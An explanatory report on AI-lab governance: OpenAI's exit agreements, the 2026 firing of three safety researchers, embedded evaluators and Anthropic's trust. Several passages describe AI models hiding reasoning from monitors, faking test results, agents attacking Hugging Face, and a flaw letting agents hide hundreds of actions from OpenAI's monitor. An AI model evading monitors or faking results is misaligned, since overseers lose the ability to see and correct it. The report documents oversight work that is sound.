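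OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team and spread its members across the company. It offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his independent work. He hesitated to accept because the help might compromise his independence or appear to. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but encouraged people to work at OpenAI if they took their influence on its culture seriously.

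Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned because the company was introducing advertising in ChatGPT, and she announced her decision in a New York Times article in February 2026. She argued that people had told the chatbot an unusual amount about themselves, and that advertising would give the company strong reasons to break its own rules on using that information. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* also reports OpenAI's position that it will label advertisements and will not let them influence the chatbot's answers. Those assurances do not answer Hitzig's objection, which was a prediction about the company's incentives.

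The same week, OpenAI dissolved a seven-person team responsible for keeping AGI development true to the company's mission. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and said the team's research was wrapping up. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January over alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had earlier opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about protecting children from exploitation. The order of events does not show that her objections led to the dismissal.

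David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports for 12 launches, resigned around the start of October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. He argued that people who have succeeded through extreme confidence expect to solve problems as they come up, and that the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care. He wanted AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields and, before building much more capable models, to develop a science of whether models behave safely when nobody is watching. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to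 slow down.

Leike, Brundage and Hitzig left OpenAI for different reasons. Leike wanted more compute and different priorities, Brundage wanted freedom to publish, and Hitzig objected to one of the company's ways of making money. A headline count of "safety resignations" hides these differences and leaves out people who stayed and said nothing, or who left and could not speak.

### How the exit agreement worked

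Piper (2024) made the exit agreement public in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* on the day Leike explained his resignation. A second article five days later included leaked documents that showed how OpenAI got people to sign.

The pressure depended on conditions OpenAI had attached to employees' equity years before they left. Staff held units in a holding company whose founding documents gave leavers 60 days to sign a general release or lose all their vested units. A general release is a promise not to sue a former employer over past events. Companies often pay severance in exchange for one, but OpenAI offered only the units the employee had already earned. New staff could learn that they would have to sign a release, but they did not see its terms until they left.

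The release covered much more than lawsuits. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, reproduces its main terms. Leavers promised never to make disparaging statements to anyone in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with no exception for true criticism. They also promised to keep the agreement itself secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke these terms became liable for all the damage OpenAI might suffer, without limit.

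Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was content or had signed a promise to stay silent. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, including some who later evaluated AI models or advised governments on AI policy. This estimate was based on an incomplete list of former staff, not on signed agreements. Several people on the original list then reported that they had never signed, and their names were removed.

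The release also barred leavers from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with employees, investors and suppliers. The post initially described this as a ban on anything that might harm the business, including support for regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the term was only meant to stop people from taking away the company's business relationships, and the post acknowledged he might be right.

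OpenAI also gave leavers little time to sign. In two cases the exit documents expired after seven days, although the company's founding documents allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to get legal advice, a company representative insisted on the seven days. Another employee, who asked for two more weeks, was warned that not signing could affect their equity.

Excerpts in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* show that after one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he would not be able to sell them. The founding documents let the company choose who took part in tender offers and, at its sole discretion, reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero. OpenAI told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked,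 and that it did not expect this to change.

Suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI in spring 2024 with $2 million in vested units and refuses to sign the exit agreement because she wants to write about the company's safety testing.

| Her situation | Value on paper | What she can sell | What she may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| She signs | $2 million | Units, at the next tender offer | No criticism of OpenAI, for life |
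| She refuses and OpenAI cancels her units | Nothing | Nothing | Criticism that reveals no confidential information |
| She refuses and OpenAI bars her from tender offers | $2 million | Nothing, unless OpenAI relents or goes public | Criticism that reveals no confidential information |

She may well suspect that OpenAI is bluffing. But even if she puts the chance of cancellation at one in four, refusing has an expected cost of $500,000, plus lawyers' fees. She has a week to decide. OpenAI's valuation has risen about tenfold since then, so her units could have been worth nearly $20 million by now, before dilution from newly issued equity. Signing costs her nothing that day, and refusing doesn't give her the right to publish the test results, because her ordinary duty of confidentiality continues.

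Kokotajlo faced this choice and did not sign. When Piper's first article appeared, he believed he had given up what would probably have become a very large sum.

### What Altman knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told her this was a change in policy. When she asked a spokesperson about that, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality".

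The next day, 18 May, Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said he was embarrassed and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The leaked documents made it harder to believe that Altman did not know about the holding company's powers to cancel units and exclude people from sales. He had signed the founding documents containing those powers on 10 April 2023, as Business Insider also reported. Kwon had signed a letter telling a leaver to sign the release within 60 days to keep vested units, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed a release. Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggest Altman did know.

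The signatures show that Altman approved the powers, but not that he had read the relevant passages or knew what OpenAI's human resources staff were writing to leavers a year later. Although chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, this one governed the equity of everyone at the company. When Piper asked how the clauses had got into it without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

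Todor Markov, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and was working for its competitor Anthropic, made a stronger accusation in April 2025. In a declaration for Elon Musk's lawsuit, which Fortune (2025) quoted, he called Altman a person of low integrity who had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the company's practices. The jury's verdict on the time limit did not settle whether Markov was right.

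### The release of May 2024 and those it left out

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and released former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

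A mutual non-disparagement clause bars the leaver and the company from criticising each other. People with enough influence to negotiate their own exit terms are the most likely to have one, and they may include the senior staff whose views would matter most. OpenAI did not name the people with mutual clauses or say how many there were.

The people OpenAI released did not all receive the same terms. In some emails, the company said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. In others, it lifted only the promises not to criticise the company or recruit its staff, and left the rest in force, including the secrecy clause. One former employee wanted to announce their release, then realised that this would reveal the agreement's existence, and had to ask the company for permission. By the end of May only five people had publicly confirmed their release, perhaps partly for this reason.

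### Would a court have enforced it?

OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's units, so courts had little opportunity to rule on its threat to do so. The case against the agreement starts from the rule that each side of a contract must give something in return for the other's promise. OpenAI gave leavers nothing new, because they had already earned their units. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

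OpenAI could have replied that the units were conditional from the beginning. Employees had accepted equity under documents that required a general release, so the company was letting them keep it in return for signing. But people who agree to sign "a general release" expect to promise not to sue, and a court might well refuse to treat that as consent to lifelong silence that the employer had not mentioned when it hired them. The court could also find the terms contrary to public policy, particularly where they would suppress a warning about danger.

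OpenAI's power to exclude leavers from tender offers was probably easier to defend, because a private company ordinarily has some freedom to decide who may sell its equity and when. A leaver would have to prove that OpenAI excluded her to punish her and that this breached a duty it owed her. She might win, but she could not sell her equity while the dispute continued.

A former employee who now works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote that according to legal advice the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. They also doubted that the informal release had much legal force, because the agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both sides. Even so, a court would probably hold OpenAI to a public promise that people had relied on.

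The METR employee had never worried about a lawsuit over reasonable criticism, but saw other reasons for keeping quiet. Confidentiality agreements covered anything observed inside the company, and a lab could also stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends there. Some researchers also wanted to be seen as neutral experts. If that is typical, removing the non-disparagement clause helped less than one might expect from the publicity, because the most valuable criticism usually relies on inside information.

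### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the regulator

In June 2024, the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies to accept four principles. Of its thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Six signed anonymously, including all those who still worked at OpenAI.

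1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It would provide an anonymous way for current and former staff to report concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would support open criticism, letting staff raise such concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
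4. It would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had conceded much of the first principle a few weeks earlier. The fourth is the most contentious, because it would require a company to tolerate leaks. An employee may be wrong about a danger, or may publish details that help competitors or attackers, and the company would have to rely on the employee's judgment that the other channels had failed. The signers answered that ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal, so without adequate channels staff would have nowhere else to raise their concerns. The signers limited the principle to information about risks and said staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once their company had created one.

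Newton complained in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the group called OpenAI reckless but offered few details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence about OpenAI's safety, but a weaker objection to the four principles, since people who fear breaching confidentiality can hardly give details before the principles are adopted.

The following month, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Their complaint relied on an existing SEC rule that prohibits companies, including private ones, from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for such reports and required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They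 also alleged that staff had to give up the rewards the SEC pays for successful tips.

They asked the SEC to make OpenAI produce its agreements and notify the people who had signed them, and to fine the company for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC rule would protect a researcher who reported that OpenAI had misled investors about a model's dangers, but not one who reported only that the model was dangerous.

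### Anthropic's non-disparagement terms

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. In mid-2024 an online forum member, citing private information, claimed that the company had asked at least some employees to promise not to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. The member knew of no case where Anthropic had withheld vested equity. Several current and former employees replied that they had never signed such an agreement, and one who left in June 2023 said that Anthropic had not offered one.

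Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, then confirmed part of the claim. Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, which give departing employees extra money in return for certain promises, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied these terms to vested equity. He also said it had started removing them from its standard agreements on 1 June 2024 because it had concluded that their routine use conflicted with its mission.

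McCandlish added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that he regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this. He said Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised concerns about safety at the company. He did not extend that promise to other criticism, such as complaints about pay or management.

Anthropic's practice was much less coercive than OpenAI's, because an Anthropic employee who refused severance gave up an extra payment, while an OpenAI employee who refused the general release risked losing pay for work already done. A secret promise affects the public similarly in both cases, because it hides why a former employee is silent.

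### What leavers sign now

OpenAI's public commitments to departing staff have not changed since May 2024, when it promised to leave non-disparagement clauses out of its standard exit paperwork and not to take vested units from people who refused to sign or who spoke out. Its recent critics appear to have relied on these commitments. Hitzig announced her resignation in the New York Times, and Robinson published his essay within days of leaving. Neither could have done so safely under the old agreement.

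The commitments cover only standard paperwork, so OpenAI may still ask an employee it dismisses, or one who negotiates extra severance, to promise silence as part of an offer. Confidentiality obligations still apply to leavers. In its assurance about tender offers, OpenAI described its past practice and expectations but did not clearly give up its power to exclude someone. That power remains valuable while OpenAI is a private company.

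Anthropic's stated policy is to leave non-disparagement terms out of its standard severance and employment agreements, and not to enforce old ones against people with safety concerns. Because of its stock market listing, former employees will not need an invitation to a tender offer to sell their vested shares.

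## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had argued openly for more caution. The company says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. They deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI and call the stated reasons a pretext.

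### The work they were doing

In late 2024 OpenAI released a model that wrote out its intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering, and much of the industry adopted the method. People or monitoring software can sometimes catch a model planning to cheat by reading its chain of thought. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that urged companies to preserve this way of monitoring models. Wang and senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. The article gives the fullest account of the dispute.

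How much a monitor can read depends on the model's internal design. A conventional language model does a limited amount of computation for each word, so on a long problem it has to write down interim results and read them back. Engineers can also build a model that carries its internal numbers forward from step to step without turning them into words. Such a model may solve harder problems while writing less. Suppose a model decides to fake a test result at step 23 of a 50-step task. A monitor might find that decision if the model writes down every step, but will miss it if the model writes down only every tenth step.

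In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing efforts to build these more opaque models. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

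Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which the company had allowed to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the records. Korbak worried that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak exchanged messages with Greenblatt on OpenAI's own system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

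Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety work can catch up, according to the letter the three researchers later wrote. She was one of nearly 1,400 people who signed a petition for pacing that summer. She roughly guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab employees. Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, collected some of the three researchers' earlier posts. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

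### The leak investigation

On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that a new technique made GPT-6 Astra more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused", although he too warned of a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was looking for the source of the leak.

The security team called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the three employees' Signal chats with him. Some of the three had turned on disappearing messages, a setting that deletes each message after a chosen time. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

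An at-will employee who refuses to unlock her phone risks dismissal for refusing. If she agrees, investigators may also see conversations unrelated to the inquiry. In this case they could see from the phones that disappearing messages were turned on, but they could not read the messages already deleted, which may have included the best evidence in the researchers' favour. Someone hiding a leak would use disappearing messages, but so would a careful engineer, and Korbak called them basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

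About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Korbak says the company told him, only orally, that he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the complaint concerned how he communicated with METR, and that nobody told him what he was supposed to have said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

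Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly opening an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department did not act when she asked it to remove that access. She says her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that in September she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive immediately.

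### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and safety bodies, and published the letter on 8 October. They asked OpenAI to honour its September promise to bring outside safety assessors into the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and to keep supporting open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with external safety organisations, and for OpenAI to share the letter widely among staff.

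OpenAI's research leaders answered publicly the next day. On assessors, they said the company was finalising contracts and would announce details within weeks. On monitoring, they agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needed to make a commitment, and pointed to the company's published research, but they did not promise to avoid any particular design. On open discussion, they said critical debate took place every day at OpenAI and many researchers already worked well with outside groups. They did not address the requests about clear rules and sharing the letter with staff.

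Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support for the three main recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. He regarded clear rules for staff as a better early test. Rules would constrain the company more, because an employee could hold it to them.

The research leaders also wrote that they would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with Wang's account, in which she opened one email by accident and reported it at once. OpenAI may know of something more serious that she left out, or it may not have applied its own standard to her.

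### What is established

OpenAI has broadened its accusation against the three researchers without making it more specific. It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to the report KJZZ carried as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It later alleged a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports the researchers' reply that they acted within the norms of the time and coordinated their dealings with outsiders with board members and top executives.

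| Matter | Both sides accept | In dispute | Neither side has documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | OpenAI chose Korbak to work with METR | Whether the researchers shared anything they should have kept secret | What they sent, and what permission they had |
| Signal | Researchers used it, and OpenAI had not approved it | How serious this was; OpenAI says it was not the only reason | The deleted messages |
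| The executive's inbox | Wang had access, which OpenAI says was not itself the problem | What she did wrong | The email and how she handled it |
| Motive | The three had raised safety concerns | Whether those concerns led to the dismissals | How OpenAI reached its decision |

The leak gave OpenAI a reason to investigate unrelated to punishing critics. But it concerned model designs that hide a model's reasoning, the subject Balesni and Korbak had been campaigning on, so their advocacy made them obvious suspects. OpenAI could therefore have singled them out because of their safety work without intending to retaliate for it. Balesni raised another possibility after the Journal's article appeared, writing that part of him hoped the explanation was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

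The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated the other employees it questioned. If colleagues had also used Signal to talk with outside researchers and kept their jobs, the company would have to explain why it dismissed these three. The evidence so far is too limited to show either serious misconduct or retaliation.

### Congress, California and OpenAI's staff

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to do so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The letter contained 11 sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November. OpenAI does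 not appear to have published a reply, and a letter from individual members cannot compel one.

The same letter cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, executives with the power to act on the concern put the schedule first. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar left out the employees' warnings.

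California sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and criticised a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state did not sue on the researchers' behalf, but the case could produce sworn evidence on how managers treated warnings. None of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI by early December. If one did, a court would have to decide whether any of their reports counted as a protected disclosure.

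Mowshowitz noted in October that OpenAI's current employees had said almost nothing in public, whereas most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Girish Sastry, a former employee, wrote that OpenAI habitually gives vague explanations and waits for people to forget. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The silence of current employees fits that report, but they might also be quiet because they know of misconduct that OpenAI has not made public, or because they do not know whom to believe.

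### The dismissals of 2024

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. In the closest precedent, The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had worked on it before moving to reasoning research. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Little has since become known about Izmailov's case.

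Aschenbrenner gave his account that June, and thezvi went through it in detail. In 2023 Aschenbrenner had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to some board members. He says this angered the company's leadership and led to a formal warning.

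The alleged leak involved a different document, in which he had collected ideas about the safety and security measures that future models would need. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments and says he checked it for secrets first. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also says OpenAI told him it dismissed him, instead of warning him again, because of the security memo. OpenAI denies that the memo was the reason.

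Aschenbrenner and Balesni both took a disagreement about safety to board members. Each sent outside researchers a document he believed contained no company secrets, and each lost his job after a leak investigation. Two cases are not enough to establish a practice, especially since both accounts come from the men themselves. Their aims also differed, as Aschenbrenner thought OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely, while Balesni wanted closer cooperation with outsiders.

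OpenAI gave a fuller explanation when it dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024. He knew which document it objected to and could argue in public that the document was harmless. Mowshowitz suggests that being so specific made OpenAI look worse and may have influenced how it handled the later dismissals. That is speculation, but any employer's lawyers would see the risk of giving specific reasons. Vague reasons are harder to rebut, but they leave the remaining staff to guess which conduct was forbidden.

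### Why safety work needs some of the secrets

AI labs have good reason to fear leaks. A rival that learns how a better model works may save months of research, and thieves and foreign governments are interested too. A few weeks before the dismissals, the authorities arrested a man for allegedly bugging confidential meetings at OpenAI, The Free Press Journal reports. Evaluators such as METR are also targets. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents from 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for access to public AI models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its precautions, such as giving researchers access only to the records of models they are authorised to see.

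Architecture is the hardest secret to share safely. An engineer can often explain the main idea of a new design in a few sentences, and an evaluator will still remember it after changing jobs. Locked computers protect a model's code much better than they protect an idea. But an evaluator needs to understand the design to find out whether a model does part of its reasoning out of sight. She can test the model's behaviour without that knowledge, but if the model writes only a short chain of thought, she may not be able to tell whether the problem was easy or the model did most of its reasoning internally.

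Researchers used to get around some of this through informal contact with each other. An employee could remove the sensitive parts of a proposal, ask an outside expert for comments and rely on a manager's approval. This works as long as everyone later agrees on what was sensitive. The letter says OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak may have had no settled rule to follow.

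### Embedded evaluators

Labs are now trying a more formal arrangement in which an outside safety assessor, called an embedded evaluator, works inside the lab with access close to an employee's. This should reduce the need for private chats, because the contract sets out what staff may share. The contract also has to set out what the evaluator may publish, and the companies have been reluctant to give up control of that.

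METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its assessment of the model GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before METR could publish it in June 2026. An evaluator who needs such approval can find a serious problem and still be unable to tell anyone outside the company.

OpenAI tried giving outside evaluators deeper access from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept its computers in the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.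 OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October. The company could redact sensitive information, and METR said some findings had been removed. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions independently. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI removed a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

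Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, goes further. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with them, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question these publicly without revealing what they cover.

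This "employee-like access" provides much of what Korbak asked for, because Anthropic employees know which subjects to avoid with METR and can discuss the rest. It would not have solved Balesni's problem, because architecture is one of the subjects to avoid. METR might conclude that a new model's reasoning had become harder to follow but not be allowed to learn why.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report at this level. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute in public. Anthropic decides who gets which level, and OpenAI also picks its own assessors, so a lab could favour evaluators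 it expects to be lenient.

Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as participants in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will carry out two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

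The assessors receive "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, including source code and training data, but have less access than employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms fall short of the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its obligations under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention Altman's promise. The company calls this a first phase, so it may still widen access.

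Even evaluators with full access to a company's files depend on what employees are willing to say, because they may not know which of thousands of documents matter until someone who works there points them out. Wang fears that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff. Employees who agree to such interviews will want to know beforehand which answers could get them fired. OpenAI's November protocols include a section on discussions between employees and assessors, which could supply some of the clear rules that the three had asked for.

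## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its stock market listing

METR's employees can look into most of what happens inside Anthropic, but they have no say in who runs it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect most of the directors. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November 2026, and its preparations for the listing changed the balance of voting power.

### How the trust works

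The trust's power comes from Class T stock, a special class that only the trust holds. Its one important right is to elect and remove certain directors. It carries no claim on Anthropic's profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder business.

Anthropic introduced this right in stages. Its first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company had lawyers look for weaknesses and turned the committee into a trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the design as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising targets.

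When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. It argued that a young company works best with few people to satisfy, and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow. This is reasonable, but the delay also left founders and investors in control of the board while Anthropic took billions of dollars from Amazon and Google.

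The trust is meant to have five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and trustees have elected their own successors since then. Each serves a one-year term, after which the others decide whether to keep them. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their advice, though they need not follow it. The chief executive therefore hears every name in advance and can argue against candidates he expects to be difficult.

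Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the lawyers' article mentions what trustees earn. If they are paid, the amount would matter, because a trustee who depends on a large annual fee has a reason to avoid making enemies before the next renewal.

The trustees receive advance notice of some decisions that could significantly change the company. An earlier version of Anthropic's charter required five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. Notice does not let the trustees block a plan, so if they disliked one they would have to persuade the directors to drop it or replace enough directors to stop it, and five days is very little time for either.

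The trustees can also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. This right is broad, but trustees have to know what to ask for, and they won't request the records of a skipped safety test if they have never heard of it.

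### The directors and trustees

On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan of Novartis to the board. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. Narasimhan joined six other directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Yasmin Razavi; Jay Kreps; Chris Liddell; and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

The announcement did not name the four directors who made up the majority. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, tried to identify them in a forum comment. The trust had clearly appointed Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. Kingston first thought the fourth was Liddell, although Anthropic had not mentioned the trust when Liddell joined in February. He later thought it more likely that the company was counting Daniela Amodei. If he is right, the trust's majority depended on the company's president, who seems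 less likely than an outsider to vote against her brother.

The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on 22 May. By Kingston's count, that left three trust appointees among six directors, and Kingston had seen no timetable for replacing Kreps. With the board split this way, a motion to dismiss the chief executive would fail on a 3–3 tie even if all the trust's appointees supported it. The trust's right to four of the seven seats gives it a majority only while it keeps those seats filled.

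The trust has also had trouble keeping five trustees. The first five were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano. Shah still chaired the trust in October 2026. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. The trust added nobody until Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, joined in June 2025, so one seat was empty for about 18 months.

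When Kingston counted again in mid-2026, he found only three trustees: Shah, Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. He thought they might represent foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the control of advanced AI less well, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning about the danger of building superintelligence. Christiano, who has the technical background the trust appears to lack, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

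### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and set up several ways to change it. The trustees and shareholders can agree to amend it. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees could also agree on amendments with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grows as the trust gains power.

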